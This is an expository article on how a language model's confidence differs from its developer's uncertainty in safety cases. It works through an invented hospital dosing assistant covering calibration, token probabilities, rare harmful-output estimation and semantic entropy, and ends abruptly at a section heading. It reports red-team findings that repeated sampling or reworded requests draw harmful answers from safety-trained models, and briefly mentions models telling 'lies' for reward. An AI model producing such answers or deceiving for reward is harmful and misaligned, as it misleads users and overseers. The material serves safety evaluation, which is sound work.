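# A language model's confidence and its developer's uncertainty: what each can support in a safety argument

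## Whose uncertainty, and about what

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning means measuring how far to rely on a model's output, and "uncertainty" is used for two kinds of measure. One comes from the model itself, as a number that is high when the model's computation strongly favours one answer. The other comes from the people who built and tested the model, and concerns how much they have found out about its mistakes.

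A model's confidence and its developer's uncertainty both bear on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whoever writes one has to estimate numerically how often the system will fail and defend the evidence for that estimate. The model's confidence may well be part of the evidence, but it cannot also establish how good the evidence is.

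### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the basic step of text generation with the words "So long and thanks for". From this context, a model computes a probability for each possible next word. In the book's simplified figure, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the computation. After "all" is added, the probability that the next word is "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. Real models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token probability is the probability a model gives to a particular next token in a given context.

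A language model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens from the context and its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A prompt changes the context but not the weights. A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights. For a given checkpoint and context, the distribution over next tokens stays the same, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Chance enters only when a token is drawn from that distribution, so an assistant can answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday even if its weights haven't changed.

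### Three quantities

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer dosing questions from its wards. (This example and all its figures are invented.) A nurse asks what dose of an antibiotic to give a child, and the model returns an answer with a confidence of 0.97.

That 0.97 is an example of **model confidence**, which is any number read from the model or its outputs that describes how sure the model is. Developers get such numbers from token probabilities, from how well several sampled answers agree, or by asking the model to state one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the field has no accepted formal definition of uncertainty in text generation, and that some researchers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. The paper treats uncertainty as a property of the distribution that the model produces for a query,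 $U^{\star}(x) = \Phi(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))$, where $x$ is the query, $\theta$ the weights and $\Phi$ the property one chooses to compute. This definition takes only the query and the weights as inputs, not the correct dose or anything the developer has learned from testing.

The **failure rate** is the share of a stated set of inputs on which a fixed model does what it should not. For the assistant, the inputs might be all the dosing questions that the wards will send next year, and the failures its wrong answers. If the model draws its answers at random, the rate also averages over the draws. The rate is a fact about the checkpoint and the questions, whether or not anyone has measured it. The same checkpoint may have quite different failure rates on an adult ward and in paediatrics, so a rate quoted without its set of inputs means very little.

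**Developer uncertainty** is what the people responsible for a model do not know, given their evidence, about how it behaves or will behave. Here they are uncertain about the failure rate. Their uncertainty shrinks as they mark more answers, even though marking does not change the model's weights.

However confident a model is, its developer can be very certain or very uncertain about how often it is wrong. Suppose a checkpoint assigns 0.5 to each of two options on every question, the lowest confidence possible. A developer who has marked a million of its answers still knows its failure rate on such questions very precisely. If another checkpoint assigns 0.999 to every answer on the day training ends, its developer, who has not marked any answers yet, knows almost nothing about its failure rate.

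### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency, and it links model confidence to the failure rate. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, give the standard illustration: if a model makes 100 predictions with probability 0.9, then 90 of them should be correct. In general, for every confidence level $q$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q.$$

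Checking the left-hand side requires marking the model's answers against an outside answer key, so calibration cannot be measured from the model alone.

Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that answered 85% of questions correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 0.85 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a pharmacist decide which answers to check.

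Baan and colleagues caution that good calibration over a dataset might not carry over to any one future prediction. They add that people confuse two readings of a predicted probability, the chance that the model is right and the share of competent people who would give that answer. If five pharmacists would split over a vaguely worded question, a model that divides its probability among their answers has matched them well, but someone who reads the probabilities as a forecast of error will conclude that the model is likely to be wrong. Writing about text classifiers, Baan and colleagues also point out that the usual training fits one mapping from inputs to probabilities and has no way to represent doubt about whether that mapping is correct. Someone therefore has to test whether a model's confidence tracks its errors.

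### The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Much of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives the usual definitions. For each input $x$, the true outcomes follow some distribution $p(y \mid x)$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in that distribution, which no amount of study removes. Epistemic uncertainty arises because a model has to estimate the unknown $p(y \mid x)$, and it can be reduced by more data, a better-specified model or a different learning algorithm. If a model predicts how patients respond to drugs, variation between patients given the same dose would count as aleatoric uncertainty, and a drug that hardly appears in the training data would bring epistemic uncertainty.

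"Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, but the word doesn't specify who lacks it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares usage in physics and in machine learning, reports that most authors tie epistemic uncertainty to "our state of knowledge", while in machine learning the term usually means uncertainty in the model's parameters after training. A developer who wants to measure what the team doesn't know may therefore compute an epistemic score and report it as that measure, when it actually describes uncertainty in the model's parameters.

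The same uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, depending on what information is available. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the uncertainty would then be epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in the ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, find that the label can change in the same way for chatbots. Suppose the nurse leaves out the child's weight. If the assistant has only that message to work from, the spread of possible correct doses is irreducible, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. If the assistant can ask a follow-up question, the uncertainty is epistemic because one reply removes the spread. Kirchhof and colleagues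 cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers choose the label themselves, as a way of communicating which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

Whether uncertainty is "reducible with more data" also depends on which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. Inputs come from two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The task is to predict a label in region 1. Examples from region 0 carry no information about the hidden bit, so the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty stays at its maximum of one bit however many of them are collected. A single example from region 1 reduces it to zero. The standard measure therefore counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic,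 but the standard definition, under which more training data removes epistemic uncertainty, excludes it because more data from region 0 would not remove it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and how data are collected. A developer who wants to know how a model handles questions about children, but tests it only on questions about adults, may be in much the same position.

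### Expected loss by the model's own lights

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to the whole scheme. They argue that two labels are too few for the distinct quantities researchers care about, so each label ends up covering several. They find "aleatoric" used for the entropy (a measure of spread) of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data, and an average over the model's possible parameters. The first two are properties of the world and the other two of the model. They find "epistemic" used for the entropy of the parameters, the information that a new observation should give about them, and the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. These are all properties of the model, and neither list includes a developer's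 ignorance of a failure rate.

Their alternative starts from a decision. Somebody has to choose an action $a$ without knowing some fact $z$, and a loss $\ell(a, z)$ measures how bad the result is. The model supplies a distribution $p$ over the possible values of $z$, its "beliefs" in the language of decision theory. Let $a^{*}$ be the action with the lowest expected loss under $p$. The uncertainty in $p$ is the loss one would then expect if $p$ were true:

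$$h[p] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\,[\ell(a^{*}, z)].$$

$h$ is the variance of $p$ under squared error loss and the Shannon entropy of $p$ under logarithmic loss. For a dosing assistant, a cruder loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one is enough. The best action is then to give the most probable answer, and the uncertainty is 1 minus that answer's probability. If the probability is 0.99, the uncertainty is 0.01.

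Performance requires a second distribution, $p_{\text{eval}}$, which serves as the reference; it might come from a panel of pharmacists. The model's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{eval}}}\,[\ell(a^{*}, z)].$$

Both formulas use the same action and loss and differ only in the source of $z$. If the pharmacists' dose differs from the assistant's, the loss is 1, but the assistant's uncertainty is still 0.01.

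The two numbers may agree. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that if one treats the model as a direct approximation of the reference and judges estimates by squared error, then the model's uncertainty is a Bayes estimator of its performance, which means it is the best available guess if the model's beliefs are sound. A safety case has to establish that those beliefs are sound, and without that the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. They conclude, "Uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model."

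Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, build on this work and reach the same limit. They split an expected loss into three terms. Two match the familiar measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and anyone with the model can compute both without knowing any correct answers. The third is the distance between the averaged model and the truth, which would generally take an oracle to compute. Jiménez and colleagues likewise criticize current estimates for leaving out systematic error, which the methods miss because they have no access to the true distribution. In their regression example, part of that error is included in the aleatoric estimate, as if it were noise in the world.

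According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the two labels, holding that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is sound and that the difficulties come from the limits of current mathematical frameworks. They may be right, but the distinction only separates kinds of uncertainty. It would still leave open whether a person who quotes a number is describing a model's distribution or a team's evidence.

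### Assurance uncertainty

Safety engineering has a vocabulary that fits the problem better. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023), which considers systems such as automated vehicles, classifies uncertainty according to whether it lies in the environment, in the observations of that environment, or in the technical system, which includes the trained model. It distinguishes these from *assurance uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument is complete and valid, which it treats as a kind of observation uncertainty whose object is the system. On this view, the developer observes the model much as a car's sensors observe the road, using limited instruments to examine something complicated.

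Burton and Herd also put the idea in terms a developer can use. Assurance uncertainty can take the form of not knowing how far the failure rate estimated from testing differs from the actual rate in operation. Statistics can account for the part of this uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of inputs. The rest depends on assumptions that need to be justified, above all that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet. A narrow statistical interval therefore provides little assurance if nobody can defend the sampling behind it. Burton and Herd also warn that the probabilities a network outputs may not indicate its actual chance of being correct, because the conditions that learning theory assumes often don't hold in practice.

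Their examples concern supervised learning, and they leave other kinds of model to later work, but the distinction doesn't depend on how the system produces its output. Assurance uncertainty includes the developer's uncertainty about a failure rate, but also uncertainty about whether the safety claim was appropriate and whether it will stay valid over time.

### The dosing assistant in numbers

Before deployment, the developer of the invented assistant tests one checkpoint on 2,000 questions, and it answers 1,700 correctly. Each answer has a confidence. Under the plan, answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 go straight to the ward, and a pharmacist checks the rest first. In the test, 1,200 answers reach 0.95. Their mean confidence is 0.99, and 12 of them are wrong. The hospital requires that under 2% of released answers be wrong.

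The requirement limits the assistant's failure rate on questions that the wards have yet to ask, and nobody has observed that rate. In a single test, the assistant failed on 12 of 1,200 questions, which is 1%, or half the limit. The model's mean confidence of 0.99 seems to imply the same rate, but it doesn't show that the assistant meets the requirement. The developer has to decide whether the test supports a claim that the failure rate is below 2%, and how much risk of being wrong comes with making that claim.

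## Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities are enough to calculate how often the dosing assistant will write a given piece of text. They can help determine how often that text will be right, but only if we also know which doses are correct.

### From scores to probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

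$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Whoever runs the model can set the temperature, $T$. Suppose the assistant has written "Give" and only "250", "500" and "125" can follow, with logits of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At 0.5, the probability of "250" rises to 0.98, and at 2 it falls to 0.63. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and "temperature 0" by convention means always choosing that token. Because the same weights and logits can give different probabilities, a developer who quotes a token probability also has to state the decoder, meaning the temperature and any other rules for choosing tokens. Some decoders discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, which also changes the probabilities.

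A whole answer needs several draws. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that a classifier produces one distribution over a fixed set of labels, while a language model produces a new one at every step. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

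If a model gives the tokens of "250 mg twice daily" probabilities of 0.84, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.55. Perhaps most of the remaining 0.30 at "twice" went to "every", as in "every 12 hours", which would mean the same thing to a nurse. In that case, the 0.70 lowers the product mostly because the same dose can be worded in more than one way.

Length has a similar effect. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.36. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives both length and wording as reasons not to treat a sequence's probability as the reliability of the answer. The usual correction for length is to average the log-probabilities and exponentiate the result. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.86 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. These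 length-normalised scores are easier to compare, but they are no longer the probability of any event. For example, the assistant writes the short answer 55% of the time, even though its score is 0.86.

### The chance of a particular reply

The product of a reply's token probabilities is the chance that this checkpoint, with this decoder, gives that reply to this prompt. A developer can compute it without a test set. The result can vary slightly between machines, and serving software can cause larger differences, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or by reporting probabilities from before the temperature setting is applied. The developer can avoid most of these differences by computing the probabilities on the system that will be deployed.

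Suppose the assistant has a 0.001 chance of recommending a tenfold overdose, in one exact form of words, in reply to one particular prompt. Ten million uses of that prompt will produce about 10,000 such replies, and if the draws are independent the count will usually fall within 200 of that. If the prompt arrives once a year, the hospital can expect one such reply in a thousand years. The token probabilities are identical in the two cases. The rate for the whole deployment is

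$$\Pr(\text{forbidden reply}) = \sum_x D(x)\, p_\theta(\text{forbidden reply} \mid x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of uses that have prompt $x$. The model supplies only the second factor. $D$ describes what nurses type, and the developer has to find that out or assume it.

A token's probability also depends on everything already in the context, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, the assistant's reasoning about the nurse's question might conclude with 250 mg half the time and 500 mg the other half. If the assistant then copies its conclusion into the answer with a probability of 0.99, the final token will show 0.99 every time, although the assistant gives each dose only about half the time. The 0.99 is the chance of that token after that particular reasoning, and it greatly overstates the chance of that dose in reply to the nurse's question.

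### Estimating rare outputs

Forbidden content, such as an overdose, can usually appear in too many wordings to list. Their total probability is fixed for a given checkpoint, decoder and prompt, but developers have to estimate it because they can't add up the probability of every wording. Plain sampling is a slow way to do this. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) put the number of samples needed to reliably estimate a probability of about $10^{-5}$ at around a million for a single prompt.

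Testers who draw one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models that had gone through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

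To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

Here $p$ is the original model, $q$ is the altered one, and $h$ is 1 if a language model judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/100. This is a sound use of sequence probabilities, because the formula needs only the probability that each model writes the text. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. Any mistakes by the judge remain in the estimate.

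Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then copy answers in sparse groups, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping, although a poor grouping makes it noisier.

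A probability measured this way applies to only one prompt, and small changes to the wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. A developer who had tested only the original would have had an accurate estimate for that wording but would have known almost nothing about the risk from people making the same request in their own words.

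Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, place the randomness in the prompts instead. Their models run at temperature 0, so each prompt has exactly one next token, and they estimate the share of prompts for which that token is a chosen target. A prompt counts in full whenever the target has the highest softmax probability, even if that probability is only 0.4. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, in which they drew each token independently. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran about four billion random prompts to find the true rates, then picked 256 target tokens with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens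 even once.

Two approaches did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling over prompts searches for inputs that trigger the target. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extrapolates into its tail, so it doesn't have to find a triggering input. Importance sampling did better overall, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest targets it often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero, a worrying error in a safety case. The strongest extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method has less bias and usually performs best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but the older extrapolation method can do better when underestimates count much more, as they usually do in a safety case.

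A deployment may receive thousands of times as many prompts as a test, so even a good estimate for the test prompts may not cover it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. Each prompt has an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. They convert $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that, say, one prompt in 100,000 would reach.

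The main experiments used two 2024 Claude models and their base versions, with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their average error was 1.7 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler statistical model. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of these elicitation probabilities were for one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

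A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. For half a million prompts at one in a million each, that chance is 39%.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and add that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen prompts, by splitting their 7,725 rewordings at random. If they split rewordings rather than original requests, nearly every request had versions on both sides of the split, which is an easier test than a new topic would be. Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by specifying their input distribution in full, but nobody can do that for a hospital's questions. The developer of the dosing assistant could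 sample last year's ward questions and estimate how often the assistant would recommend an overdose on similar questions. The developer would need separate evidence that next year's questions will be similar.

### The chance that the answer is correct

When the assistant gives "250" a probability of 0.84, a reader may take this as an 84% chance that 250 mg is the right dose. This assumes the model is calibrated, which is a fairly good assumption for some models.

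Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, penalises the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this should produce calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from its preferred answers would lower the penalty, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. Their explanation relies on the plausible assumption that pretraining finds these improvements.

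*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) directly tested the calibration of 45 pretrained checkpoints by recalibrating their next-token probabilities. This reduced the loss on fresh text by less than 0.34%, so there was very little miscalibration to correct.

These tests compare the probabilities with text. If three in ten documents still print an outdated dose, a calibrated model should give that dose a probability of 0.3, even if the dose is dangerous. The next token and the correct answer match more often in multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter and the answer key is usually right. Much of the early evidence, including work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023, came from such questions.

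Hospitals usually deploy models that developers have trained further after pretraining to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Researchers usually cite the GPT-4 report for the harm this further training does to calibration, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites it for the finding that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and finds that tuned models are overconfident regardless of which instruction dataset the developers used. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers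 had the same meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

The causes are less clear than the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes the effect partly to benchmarks, most of which reward guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not measure its effect. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, these models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

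Developers can limit the damage. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards targets that leave a little probability for other tokens, reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer can also adjust the reported probabilities after training by fitting a temperature to a set of marked answers. But none of these results automatically transfers to another checkpoint, let alone from exam questions to questions about paediatric doses.

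Overconfidence affects only the second reading. If further training raises the probability of "250" from 0.84 to 0.99 while 250 mg remains the wrong dose, the assistant really will write "250" 99% of the time at a temperature of 1.

### Claims about the dosing assistant

With token probabilities alone, the developer can claim that this checkpoint, under stated decoder settings, gives an exact reply to an exact prompt with a probability of 0.001. The developer can also claim that an update has lowered that probability on a given list of prompts. Multiplying the probability by the number of times the prompt appears in the hospital's logs gives the expected number of such replies. A claim about every reply that recommends an overdose, however worded, also needs a judge to identify those replies and an estimate of sampling error. To cover the wards as a whole, the developer needs a defensible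 sample of the questions asked there.

The claim that fewer than 2% of released answers are wrong needs evidence beyond the model's confidence. In the developer's test, the mean confidence of those answers matched the share that were right, but the developer had to mark the answers to find this out. The mean could have been the same with ten times as many errors. Because the test was finite, the match is still subject to statistical error.

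## Reading agreement among sampled answers

A low probability for "250 mg twice daily" may only mean that the assistant often writes "250 mg every 12 hours" instead. To see whether the assistant is unsure of the dose itself, a developer can ask the same question several times and compare what the answers mean. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers to one question differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a general method for catching errors.

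### From answers to a number

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from one model at a temperature of 1, so the answers could differ. They then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entailed the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. They used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge entailment, and gave it the question along with the answers. "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The program compared each new answer with the first member of every existing group and started a new group if none matched.

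Each group then needs a probability. The standard version adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in a group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the samples. It doesn't need token probabilities, and it performed about as well. The last step is to compute the entropy of the group probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

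Suppose that seven of the assistant's ten answers to the nurse mean 250 mg, two mean 500 mg and one means 125 mg. In the discrete version,

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The formula depends on the sizes of the groups but not on which group is right, so the result is 0.80 whether the correct dose is 250 mg or 500 mg.

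Now suppose that all ten answers mean 250 mg and the correct dose is 500 mg. The answers form one group with a probability of 1, and because $\ln 1 = 0$, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were correct.

The score applies to the question, so the 250 mg and 125 mg answers both get 0.80. Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. A developer who needs a score for a particular answer could use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.7 for 250 mg and 0.1 for 125 mg.

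The result also depends on how finely the judge separates meanings. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year and others the exact date. The judge put these answers in different groups, which raised the entropy even though they didn't conflict.

### Errors that change from sample to sample

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random sample might well give a different answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They excluded answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or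 generalisation. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that AI's most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

They tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions that included trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687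 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including consistent wrong answers, which the method can't detect, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy finds unstable errors. But Farquhar and colleagues also withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. This encouraged the type of error they were looking for.

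### Wrong answers that repeat

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its usefulness depends on how often a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers fell into one group. For ERNIE-21B-A3B on English trivia, about 14% of these unanimous answers were wrong. For Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese factual questions, the figure was about 44%.

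Ma and colleagues argue that this follows from using probabilities, which only compare an answer with the others the model might give. They propose using the logits instead. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 11. They argue that the discarded overall level carries information, because logits tend to be higher on material that the model has trained on thoroughly. Their score averages the logits of the tokens in a group's answers. On the unanimous questions it reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, a modest gain over the 0.50 that semantic entropy necessarily gets. They concede that the training loss does not fix the level of the logits, so the method relies on side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

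The blind spot also appears in newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets of 30 to 200 items each. The five public datasets covered finance and law questions, ambiguous questions, questions that combine several Wikipedia passages, reading comprehension, and handwritten cheques. The team, which works at the bank BNY, built the other two from invented financial texts to summarise and from long regulatory and company documents. They usually sampled ten answers per item. Among items where the model hallucinated (gave an answer with false or unsupported content), the share with only one meaning group ranged from 39% for the ambiguous questions to 99% for the financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, not far from the 0.5 expected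 from guessing.

Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of testing for entailment. Two texts that differ in only one number can have very similar embeddings, so some of the groups may contain answers that conflict, and a stricter test might find fewer cases of full agreement. A developer who grouped doses this way could easily put "250 mg twice daily" with "500 mg twice daily". Farquhar and colleagues had also withheld the passages for the reading comprehension questions, while Pawar and colleagues supplied them, so the fall from 0.79 can't be attributed to newer models alone.

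Token probabilities can reveal some of the errors that agreement misses. Pawar and colleagues built a score from the entropy over the few most likely tokens at each step and from how much the model's confidence varied between samples. They applied it to the items whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. On six of the seven datasets, the median score was higher for hallucinated items than for sound ones, so a model that repeats a wrong answer often gives its tokens slightly less probability. But the scores overlapped heavily. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated items scored below the median sound item, compared with the 50% expected from a score unrelated to errors. Classifiers that combined both signals did best or tied for best in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset that could be scored, but training them requires marked answers from the same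 task.

### Persistent and recoverable errors

Rewording a question, like resampling it, can test whether an error is stable. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried up to 30 rewordings that added no hints, along with different instructions and decoder settings. They classed an error as recoverable if any of these attempts gave the right answer, and as persistent if none did and the model never expressed doubt. In the third category, the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once.

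The word "confabulation" can confuse anyone reading both papers. Kim and colleagues use it for persistent errors, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for unstable ones, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

With ten rewordings, 36% of the errors were persistent, 62% were recoverable and 2% came with an admission of doubt. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the answer "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4% and the share with an admission of doubt rose to 32%. They also tested seven existing uncertainty-based error detectors. Without this instruction, the detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones. With it, they missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained and still 36% of the recoverable ones. These miss rates are averages over detectors that differed widely. The two kinds of error differed more clearly in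 how often they were corrected. The methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones.

Recoverable errors are not always unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. The assistant might answer 250 mg all ten times when a question is worded one way, and give the correct 500 mg when it is worded another way. That error is recoverable, but its semantic entropy is zero. The assistant might also give three different wrong doses and never the right one, which would be a persistent error with high entropy. This may partly explain why the detectors did about equally well on both types without the invitation.

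It therefore helps a developer to reword a question as well as resample it, since conflicting answers to two wordings reveal a problem that may not show up in ten samples of one wording. But a developer can sort errors into persistent and recoverable only for questions whose correct answers are already known. The labels also depend on which rewordings the developer tries. Trying another rewording can change an error's label from persistent to recoverable but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

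### The error from few samples

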